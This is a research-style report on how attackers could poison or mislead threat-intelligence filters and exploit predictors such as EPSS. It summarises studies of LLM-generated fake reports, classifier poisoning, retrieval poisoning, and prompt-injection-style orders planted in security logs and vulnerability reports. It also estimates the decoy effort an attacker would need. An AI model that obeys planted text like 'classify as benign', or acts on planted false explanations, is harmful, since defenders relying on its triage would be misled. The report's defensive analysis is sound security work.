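Publicly confirmed cases of deliberate poisoning are rare, but false claims circulate. Shafee and colleagues describe criminals who advertise supposedly stolen data that turns out to be fake or old, and news sites and threat feeds that repeat the claims before anyone checks them. In one example from January 2024, the car-rental company Europcar denied a breach of 50 million users and said the data was fake.

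### Fake threat reports from GPT-2

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. (They are not the Maryland group behind StingRay.) They trained it further on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 CVE records and 500 reports about hacking groups, which took 23 hours. Then they gave it the first sentence of a genuine text and let it write the rest.

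The generated text mixed true and false statements. When prompted with a sentence about APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, the model placed the group in Moscow. When prompted with the start of a CVE description for a WordPress plugin, it named the right plugin but the wrong version and attack type.

Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience then judged whether texts were true or fake. The 56 genuine texts and 56 generated ones were split into two sets so that nobody saw both versions of the same text. Each person rated 56 texts and wasn't allowed to look anything up.

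| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts (280 ratings) | 206 (74%) | 74 (26%) |
| Generated texts (280 ratings) | 220 (79%) | 60 (21%) |

The professionals got 266 of 560 ratings right, or 47.5%. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its table. They accepted about three quarters of both the genuine and the fake texts, and the five-point difference between the acceptance rates for the two groups could easily be chance.

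The professionals weren't allowed to look anything up, so the study shows that they can't reliably spot fakes by reading alone. At work they might accept fewer than 79% of them, since a quick search would have shown that APT41 is Chinese. The result is still relevant to automated systems, because a classifier that sees only the text can't check facts elsewhere either.

Most of the fakes paired products with unrelated attacks, but the professionals tended to accept them if the sentences were well formed. The fakes they caught had more language errors, so Ranade and colleagues suggested software that looks for such errors. That was reasonable for GPT-2 but is a poor defence against newer models that rarely make them. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) cites a more recent study which concluded that people, whatever their background, couldn't recognise generated threat reports.

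Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not establish whether a report is true, because honest analysts also use language models to write reports and a person can write a false one. A detector might help when many similar posts appear suddenly, where the style is one clue among several.

### Two false answers in a knowledge graph

Ranade and colleagues also fed fake text to a system that builds a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "campaign X uses technique Y". In the text's account of the well-known attack on SolarWinds software, a malicious user "clicks an icon" to connect a service page to a target. The system classified "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack techniques and linked both to the SolarWinds hack.

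A query for campaigns that used this icon technique then returned the SolarWinds hack. A query for the techniques used in that hack returned four answers, two from genuine reports and two from the fake one.

The demonstration used one fake text, which the researchers put into the system themselves. They didn't measure how many fakes the system would accept or how many wrong answers it would give, and the false facts were more silly than dangerous. Still, the query results listed true and false answers side by side with nothing to tell them apart. If the graph stored the source of each link, a user could ignore links that rest on a single unknown author. Ranade and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by attaching real sources to false facts.

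Several of the same researchers had already proposed a reputation check in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018). Their software scores the trustworthiness of incoming information, partly to catch text that contradicts valid intelligence. Detecting a contradiction requires existing intelligence to compare with the new text, and this is often missing when a vulnerability is new.

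### Harmless text that looks like a warning

Shafee and colleagues tested the filter at step 2. They started with 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018, of which 11,074 were about security. For each security tweet, a language model trained on security text identified the three words that mattered most for classification. ChatGPT-4o then kept those words and rewrote the text around them so that it was no longer about security.

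One example is an announcement for an Apache MINA "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module" with a CVE-like number and a "performance rating" of 10/10. The announcement describes an upgrade, but at a glance it looks like a report of a severe vulnerability, because RCE normally stands for remote code execution and 10/10 is the highest severity score.

The tests covered ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5-mini and a convolutional neural network that other researchers had built to find security tweets. The network recognises short patterns of words. The table shows each classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts it accepted as security-related. The refined prompt went through five rounds of improvement, and the report excerpts come from 400 threat reports published from 2020 to 2024.

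| Classifier | Tweets, first prompt | Tweets, refined prompt | All report excerpts | Longer excerpts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

ChatGPT-4o thus failed to recognise most of the texts it had written. The neural network did much worse, presumably because it relies more on individual words, which the attack preserves.

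The 97% acceptance rate depends on conditions that favour the attacker. The researchers improved the prompt by checking which texts fooled that same neural network, which an outsider couldn't easily do with a company's private filter. The network had also been trained on the tweets that ChatGPT-4o rewrote, though the equally high rate on the report excerpts suggests this made little difference. Finally, three analysts removed 1,340 unconvincing texts before the test. The network accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734 (97%), but 85% of everything ChatGPT-4o had generated, so the paper gives both figures.

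The researchers also tested the neural network on 11,074 genuine security texts mixed with 5,000 ordinary texts and 5,000 fakes. It scored a random security text above a random non-security one 52% of the time, close to guessing. This is hard to explain, because half of the non-security texts were ordinary ones, which the network should recognise easily. If it ranked all of those below the security texts and couldn't tell the fakes from genuine texts at all, the result would be 75%. To get 52%, the fakes would have had to outscore genuine security texts about 95% of the time. That is possible for fakes designed around the words that most raise the network's score, but it may also point to a problem with the test.

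### Flooding and poisoning the same filter

For the flooding attack, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each security tweet ten times, and the neural network accepted 97,865 of the 110,740 paraphrases (88%). A simpler program replaced names in the tweets with others of the same kind, such as one product name with another, and the network accepted 82% of its output.

A reworded security tweet is still about security, so accepting it isn't really an error. The result shows that a relevance filter doesn't stop repetition. After the attack, an analyst would face almost nine paraphrases for every original tweet, and removing exact copies wouldn't help. The study didn't test the flooded dashboard with analysts, or test software that groups similar posts before showing them, so the damage to analysts' work is an inference.

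The poisoning attack assumed that analysts had confirmed the fakes, which then entered the training data with the label "security-related". The network was retrained seven times, with more fakes each time.

| Fakes in the training data | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 4,500 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 9,402 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

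The network tolerated thousands of fakes before it got much worse. At the end, nearly half of the texts with the "security-related" label were fakes, and the network missed half of the genuine ones. (One of the rounds left out of this table has a recall that doesn't fit its own count of missed texts, so the exact path of the decline is uncertain.)

In practice, an attacker would have to get all 9,402 fakes past human analysts. In the simulation, the three analysts who "confirmed" the fakes had earlier removed the unconvincing ones. They knew all the texts were fake and judged only whether each one resembled security text. An analyst who asked whether each alert was true would probably reject many more. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that using the same people for both steps could have biased the result.

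The proposed defence is to check facts before step 2 by looking at the account's age and behaviour, comparing claims with databases such as the CVE list, and seeking confirmation from other sources. The fake upgrade notice might fail such a check if software looked up its CVE number, but paraphrases of true tweets would pass because their content is correct.

### When the attacker is the only source

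Some systems retrieve documents and have a language model use them to answer analysts' questions. Jia and colleagues tested a case in which an attacker publishes a blog post calling a web domain harmless before using the domain in an attack. Nobody else has written about the domain, so when an analyst asks about it, the system retrieves the post and the model answers "benign". A false claim that a new vulnerability is impossible to exploit could work the same way in the first hours after disclosure.

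Their defence, AuthRank, scores documents by how much support they have from others. It borrows from PageRank, the method that Google used to rank web pages:

$$s_i=\frac{0.15}{n}+0.85\sum_{j} s_j\,\frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of document $i$, $n$ is the number of documents, and $w_{ji}$ is a language model's estimate of how strongly a later document $j$ builds on document $i$. A document scores well if other well-supported documents build on it. The researchers then adjust the score for the document's age and its authors' earlier work.

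With these scores, the model answered that it didn't know whether the domain was dangerous. In another test, an attacker planted ten false passages for each of five questions about hacking groups. The model answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it retrieved only planted passages. The collection contained only about 300 excerpts, and the researchers call the tests illustrative.

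The same mechanism gives a low score to an honest newcomer who reports the first attack on V, because no other document supports the report yet. Jia and colleagues recognise this but didn't measure how often it happens. The 2015 filter on Twitter accounts had the same drawback. An attacker could also try to raise the score of a planted document by publishing others that support it, but the tests didn't cover this.

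### Planted text and language-model triage

Language models can also rate vulnerabilities from the reports that researchers submit. Researchers want their findings to sound serious because rewards usually rise with severity. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports whose severity the reporter and the vendor had agreed on. It shows how far ordinary wording can move a rating, but it isn't an attack study, because nobody had planted anything in the reports.

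The best combination of model and prompt chose the correct severity level for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, and the worst did so for 91%. When given an example report, no model correctly classified more than one of the 25 low-severity vulnerabilities.

Feng and colleagues traced many errors to three causes. Models treated what a flaw might lead to as something the report had shown, took large damage as evidence that an attack crossed a security boundary, and assumed the worst where information was missing. In one report, a user could change an email address without entering a password. A more advanced model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter hadn't claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the reporter's claims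 from the observed effect, the score fell to 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, and published ratings disagreed on three of those.

Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible route to serious damage is enough for a high score, while a low score requires evidence that there are no worse routes. Creating a decoy therefore seems easier for a forger than hiding V. Most of the eight models are now old, so current ones may make fewer of these errors.

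Direct attacks on related tasks have had mixed results. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Alexopoulos and colleagues attacked language models that review proposed code changes. They refined the changes' descriptions until the models missed 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities, although crude descriptions sometimes made the models more suspicious. Thornton found that misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test of 100 samples.

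Whether an attack succeeds may depend on whether the added text gives orders or offers a false explanation. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added orders such as "classify as benign" to security logs. When the orders were in half of the fields that an attacker could write to, neither Gemini 4 nor a smaller model dismissed a case because of them. When they were in every such field of the attack's own records, the smaller model wrongly dismissed one case but kept three that it would otherwise have dismissed. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack that instead adds text claiming that a suspicious program is a legitimate security tool and explaining away its behaviour, which leads the model to reason its way to the wrong conclusion.

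Software can search for suspicious instructions, but a false explanation is harder to detect because it looks like any other explanation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that ALIBI's developers got better protection by keeping unverifiable comments away from the model than by telling it to distrust them. In vulnerability triage, the model could rate the code and the reproduction steps before seeing the reporter's account of the impact, though none of these studies tested that approach.

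### What carries over to an exploit predictor

A fake post about a harmless vulnerability, D, would meet these steps in a predictor that uses social media:

1. **Collection.** A predictor that collects every post naming a CVE, as the third version of EPSS did, has no relevance filter to fool. The 97% therefore matters only if the owner adds a similar filter as protection, in which case it suggests that the filter wouldn't help much. The post must also name a real CVE, since an invented number adds nothing to D's count.
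2. **Volume counts.** The flooding result carries over. If 40 honest posts name D, ten paraphrases of each would add 400, or about 350 if a filter like the neural network accepted 88%. The attacker still needs accounts, which language models don't make cheaper, so counting accounts instead of posts would limit the effect.
3. **Word features.** Language models make StingRay harder to spot. A person would notice its strings of keywords, but a model can put the same words into believable sentences. This wouldn't raise the success rates of 6% to 56%, since those simulations had no reader who could reject odd tweets. It would make them more realistic.
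4. **Extracted facts.** Where a language model tags CVEs from articles, as for Tenable's score, one convincing article could change a tag, much as one blog post changed the answer about the web domain. Neither that test nor the knowledge graph gives any idea how far a predictor's score would move.
5. **Training labels.** The fall in the F1 score to 0.57 doesn't carry over. It happened because fakes entered the training data with the wrong label. Posts about D can't change its label in an exploit predictor's training data, though they can still weaken the words or counts they contain, as StingRay does.
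6. **Features from elsewhere.** Even a perfect flood of posts would have changed only the three Twitter counts in the third version of EPSS.

A model that predicts severity from the CVE description alone is more exposed than EPSS, because the person requesting the CVE may write the model's entire input.

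## Who gains from hiding a real exploit or promoting a false one

Someone who has a working exploit and needs unpatched victims has the strongest reason to make a vulnerability look harmless. More people gain from making a vulnerability look more dangerous than it is, since that requires neither an exploit nor a victim.

### The owner of a working exploit

An exploit is most valuable while nobody else knows about the flaw. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) summarises a study that searched records from 11 million computers with Symantec software and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before public disclosure. These zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malware variants a day that used these flaws. Bilge and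 Dumitras think other criminals were mostly reusing exploits that had already worked.

EPSS scores only published CVEs, so an undisclosed flaw has no score to lower, and nobody needs to fool a predictor during those 312 days. The flaw's owner wants it to stay secret, and buyers paid for that secrecy. Bilge and Dumitras put the market value of a new vulnerability at $5,000 to $500,000, depending partly on how long it stayed undisclosed. They add that criminals may hold an exploit back until they find a suitable target, so that nobody discovers the flaw.

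After disclosure, the owner gains from slow patching. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe attackers who go after large numbers of ordinary computers. Out of $N$ computers, a share $\theta$ has the flaw, and patching removes them at a rate $\lambda$, so $N\theta e^{-\lambda t}$ are still vulnerable after $t$ days. If each vulnerable computer brings in $r$ a day, the exploit earns this much over its whole life:

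$$\int_0^\infty rN\theta e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{rN\theta}{\lambda}$$

The formula leaves out running costs and the attacker's preference for getting money sooner, both of which the full model includes. Halving the patching rate doubles the income.

A predictor influences only part of that rate, though. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. If it takes exactly six months, $\lambda$ is about 0.013 a day, and the exploit earns as much in total as it would in 78 days at its initial daily income. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a fifth of the victims patch in the order a predictor suggests, and that hiding V makes them patch half as fast. The total then rises by 20%, to 94 days' worth of initial income. For a large ransomware campaign, the increase could easily cover the price of some fake accounts.

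An attacker who holds an exploit for a disclosed flaw seldom has the flaw to himself for long. Other criminals who attack it benefit from the same delay in defenders' response without doing any of the manipulation, and their attacks draw attention to the flaw. Manipulation therefore makes most sense for an attacker who is still alone, and some are. VulnCheck (2026) reported that roughly a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. But these criminals had kept their code out of public view without planting false signals. Withholding code is the form of suppression with the best evidence behind it. The clearest case of someone altering public records is at CNNVD, where the database's own operator backdated entries.

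### People who gain from a false alarm

An attacker who is about to use V may want security teams to spend that week on something else. The junk repositories for React2Shell had roughly that effect, but their creators' motives are unknown, as is whether criminals have ever staged such a distraction on purpose. The attacker would have to choose the decoy carefully, because if it is in the same product as V, the team may install an update that fixes both.

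Some criminals disguise malware as exploit code to get curious people to download it, as with the fake React2Shell scanner that Hackread reported. They benefit from a vulnerability that is already famous, because people search for its exploit, so they have little reason to care about the vulnerability's score. One more repository hardly changes a predictor's inputs for a famous flaw. It could matter more for a flaw with no public exploit, where the malicious repository might be the only one and switch on a yes/no feature by itself.

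Sellers of security products can gain from alarm without faking any signal. Allodi and colleagues write that the usual advice to fix every severe vulnerability often leads to disproportionate measures that only address "threat inflation" by security vendors. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) argued that the AI company Anthropic had generated hype about AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Of the 23,019 findings Anthropic claimed, Garrity traced 126 to published CVEs and one to real attacks.

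That comparison is a bit harsh, since a flaw that developers fix before anyone attacks it also counts as unexploited. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, has its own interest in what customers worry about, and so does Morphisec. Exaggeration differs from manipulation, but a predictor that counts web mentions counts both the same way.

Researchers who want credit have an incentive to promote false exploits, and some bogus CVEs probably came from them. People who sell exploits have an incentive to hide real ones, at least before disclosure, because publicity destroys the exploits' value.

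### Whether faster attacks make suppression pointless

Hiding V is useless if everyone already knows that attackers are using it. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. In 29% of cases it dated from the day of CVE publication or earlier, up from 23.6% in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the share fell back to 23.4% of 495 vulnerabilities. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) break down like this:

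| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80. These are dates of evidence, so the attacks may have started earlier.

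Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* gives a much more dramatic figure, an estimated mean time to exploit of −7 days, or a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers first exploit nine vulnerabilities ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is −7. Google and VulnCheck also track different sets of vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck counts from publication of the CVE instead of from the patch.

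In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the time until a vulnerability entered CISA's catalogue depends heavily on which average is used. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. Rapid7 concludes that "the predictive window has collapsed", but VulnCheck's figures don't support that for exploited vulnerabilities in general. More than 60% of those in the first half of 2026 had no known exploitation in the month after publication.

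Suppression achieves little for roughly a quarter of exploited vulnerabilities, because evidence of attacks already exists by the time the CVE is published and scored. For the rest, a low score could delay patching between the CVE's publication and the first report of an attack. Garrity notes that a recent CISA directive, BOD 26-04, recommends patching within as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation or other signs of high risk.

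Delay probably hurts poisoning more than evasion. An attacker using StingRay has to wait for the model to be retrained, and every month of waiting makes it more likely that someone else will exploit the same vulnerability first. Someone who promotes decoys against a fixed model can see the result within days.

Early exploitation also isn't growing as fast as the number of CVEs. Garrity found that about 200 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 showed evidence of exploitation within 31 days, in line with the two previous years. The number of new CVEs grew 45% from the previous six months.

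### How many decoys it takes

In a hypothetical example, a team has 10,000 open vulnerabilities and repairs the 1,000 with the highest scores each month. One of them, V, ranks 700th. An attacker who wants to keep V off the repair list but can't lower its score must raise the scores of 301 lower-ranked vulnerabilities above V's. An attacker who wants to get a harmless vulnerability onto the list only has to raise that one's score.

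With a capacity of $c$ repairs and V at rank $r$, the attacker needs $c-r+1$ decoys:

| Repairs per month | Decoys needed to push out V |
|---|---|
| 660 | None, because the team wouldn't reach V anyway |
| 750 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 301 |
| 1,550 | 851 |
| 3,000 | 2,301 |

The rows for 660 and 1,550 match repair rates that Jacobs and colleagues cite: 660 is the upper limit for the slowest quarter of companies, and 1,550 is the median. Deception therefore takes the least effort, or is unnecessary, against the teams that are furthest behind on repairs.

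Promoting the 301 decoys delays V's repair by only one month. After the team makes its 1,000 repairs, V is at the top of the remaining list. Keeping it off the next list would take another 1,000 decoys, or fewer if newly published vulnerabilities rank above it. Hiding V this way for half a year would therefore require thousands of decoys.

The attacker needs the smallest score increases if he promotes the vulnerabilities just below V, ranked 701st to 1,001st. If he lifts all of them above V, the team repairs the same vulnerabilities as before, except that the one formerly ranked 1,001st replaces V, so the amount of wasted work would not reveal the attack. If he instead promotes 301 harmless vulnerabilities from the bottom of the list, the team wastes 30% of the month's repairs, and each decoy's score must rise by far more than the 0.04 percentage points in the Morphisec test.

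An attacker would find this harder than the example suggests, because he knows the public scores but not what software the team runs. A decoy in a product the team doesn't use takes up no place on its list. To target many organisations at once, he would need decoys in widely used products, and V would rank differently on each team's list.

An attacker may need fewer decoys when a team counts each affected machine as a separate item. If V is on one machine and each decoy is on 50, seven decoys are enough. Teams that repair everything above a fixed score avoid this problem as long as they can finish the list.

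A single decoy does little damage. The team makes one unnecessary repair and drops the vulnerability in 1,000th place, which was the least likely on the list to matter. Someone who promotes one false exploit therefore probably wants something other than to disrupt the repair queue, such as downloads, publicity or a sale.

### Whether mass attacks give themselves away

If attackers use V on thousands of targets, sensors should detect them whatever people post online. CrowdSec and the Shadowserver Foundation, which collect attack data from large networks, were the first to report exploitation of 121 of the 495 vulnerabilities in Garrity's count. Even a single sensor can be enough. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* (2026) describes how a volunteer's sensor recorded an attempted zero-day attack on a Citrix NetScaler, a network device, on 24 September 2026.

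Sensors can sometimes warn of a flaw that nobody has announced. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* reports that surges of activity preceded the disclosure of 33 CVEs by a median of 11 days. The company tracked 147.8 million sessions aimed at 18 vendors' products over 103 days. A surge shows that someone is interested in a vendor's devices, but it doesn't identify the flaw, so it can't raise the score of a particular CVE. A defender would also want to know how often a surge isn't followed by a disclosure.

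In 2008, the Conficker worm exploited a Windows flaw to infect about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected, according to Bilge and Dumitras. Sensor networks have improved since then, but coverage is still patchy. VulnCheck operates real vulnerable machines as bait, and these recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities. CISA had added just 12 of those 61 to its catalogue. Seventy-nine different sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one vulnerability, so an organisation that follows only one or two feeds will learn about many attacks late.

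Suciu found that victims often describe attacks on social media, and his detector used such posts to identify exploits a median of five days before a commercial intrusion-prevention product did. An attacker who drowned out those posts could have delayed detection by a few days, even if sensors eventually caught the exploit.

Mass attacks are generally noticed, but often only after the first victims are hit, and someone hiding an exploit would benefit from that delay. The warning must also reach the people who patch, and a team that looks only at EPSS scores may miss it.

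An attacker with few targets can hide from sensors for much longer than one with many, and he has less need to influence a predictor. If he has chosen his victims in advance, he cares whether those few organisations patch the vulnerability, and distorting a public score is a clumsy way to delay them.

### Choosing a low score instead of forging one

An attacker can look up the scores and use a vulnerability that already has a low one. In December 2022, the sensors that Jacobs and colleagues used recorded attacks on almost 8,000 CVEs, of which about 2,500 scored below the 36% cut-off and about 1,400 scored below 8.8%.

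Jacobs and colleagues considered whether attackers might deliberately turn to low-scored vulnerabilities as more defenders adopted EPSS, but they knew of no evidence of this. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* raises the possibility that some attackers take advantage of the time EPSS needs to catch up, knowing that teams patch slowly while a score is low. Nucleus sells a product meant to close that gap.

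An attacker can look up scores for free and pick a flaw that already scores low, whereas changing a score takes accounts, repositories and possibly months of waiting. But the attacker then needs an exploit for that flaw. Many flaws score low because they are in obscure products or require an account on the target, which also makes them less profitable. Allodi and colleagues argue that the cost of developing a new exploit governs what mass attackers do. In their model, a second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no new computers, so it isn't worth developing until the first stops working.

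A study of pairs of attacks, recorded over three years on more than a million computers with Symantec software, found that attackers reuse old exploits for a long time. The second attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only about 800 days after the first. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. People who change tools this slowly are unlikely to be choosing them by a score that changes daily. The researchers note that a shortage of skilled exploit developers could also explain the pattern. Their data were also collected more than a decade ago.

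An attacker can choose a flaw that already has a low score or try to keep another flaw's score down. Which is cheaper depends on what he already has. If he is deciding which exploit to develop next, choosing a low-scoring flaw costs him almost nothing extra. If he has already paid for an exploit for one flaw, a new exploit may cost far more than trying to keep that flaw's score down. He can also do neither and attack organisations that are slow to patch.

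If attackers shifted towards low-scored vulnerabilities, the change would be measurable. For instance, they would exploit more than 2 in 100 of the flaws scored at 2% within 30 days. Predicted and observed rates matched closely in the December 2022 test of the third version of EPSS, but that version's scores weren't public yet, so attackers couldn't have reacted to them. Repeating the comparison every year on published scores could detect a shift. Retraining would gradually correct for it, because the model would learn from the recorded attacks.

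### Cheap text and code

Language models have made decoys easier to produce. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers, and linked much of the increase from the previous year to AI-generated code, some of it broken or misleading. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found that 19% (about 4,100) of the 21,667 vulnerabilities it collected in the first half of 2026 already had public or functional exploit code. Flashpoint tracked 239 vulnerabilities under attack in the same period, some of which may have been older.

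If exploit code exists for many vulnerabilities that nobody attacks, a retrained model will give the existence of such code less weight, much as if someone had poisoned its training data. Someone who wants to hide a real exploit would benefit without having to do the poisoning themselves.

The growing number of CVEs also makes false alarms worse. Garrity found that the ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to new CVEs fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. If a predictor catches 60% of exploited vulnerabilities and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a drop in the exploited share from 2.7% to 1.4% would lower its precision from 62% to 46%, even if no attacker manipulated its inputs.

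Easy generation may matter less to someone who wants to hide V, for two reasons. It doesn't remove honest warnings or supply accounts that look real, and it may also make real exploits less expensive to develop. In the model of Allodi and colleagues, an attacker with no development costs can deploy a new exploit whenever he likes.

Their data contain one example, a pair of similar flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The model predicts only one exploit per version, but attackers used both because the code for one was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other. If language models make such adaptations easy, an attacker whose exploit draws attention might switch to another flaw instead of trying to influence a score.

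The figures so far don't show such a change in what attackers exploit. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. These figures cover the use of AI to find flaws, not to write exploits, and evidence of exploitation often takes months to appear. For now, easily generated exploit code seems to help people who promote false exploits more than people who hide real ones.

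### The search for manipulation by real attackers

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report of a real attacker deliberately manipulating a deployed exploit predictor. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no such manipulation in 2023, two versions of EPSS ago. The only publicly described attempt to move a live EPSS score was a demonstration by a vendor, Morphisec.

This absence is weak evidence, because successful suppression would look the same as an ordinary mistake. If attackers had deliberately kept ten of the 2,500 low-scored vulnerabilities of December 2022 below the cut-off, nobody could tell which ten from the scores alone. Promotion leaves more traces, but a fake exploit repository made to raise a harmless flaw's score looks much like one made by someone who wanted attention or trusted a language model.

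The lack of known cases is also consistent with attackers' incentives. An attacker can withhold exploit code, attack before disclosure, target organizations that patch slowly, or use a vulnerability with a low score, and all of these are simpler than influencing a model.

EPSS's developers could look for manipulation in their own records. For each vulnerability that attackers exploited despite a low score, they could check whether older, unexploited vulnerabilities with similar descriptions had received an unusual burst of posts or repositories before the last retraining. Running the same check on vulnerabilities that nobody exploited would show how often such bursts occur by chance.
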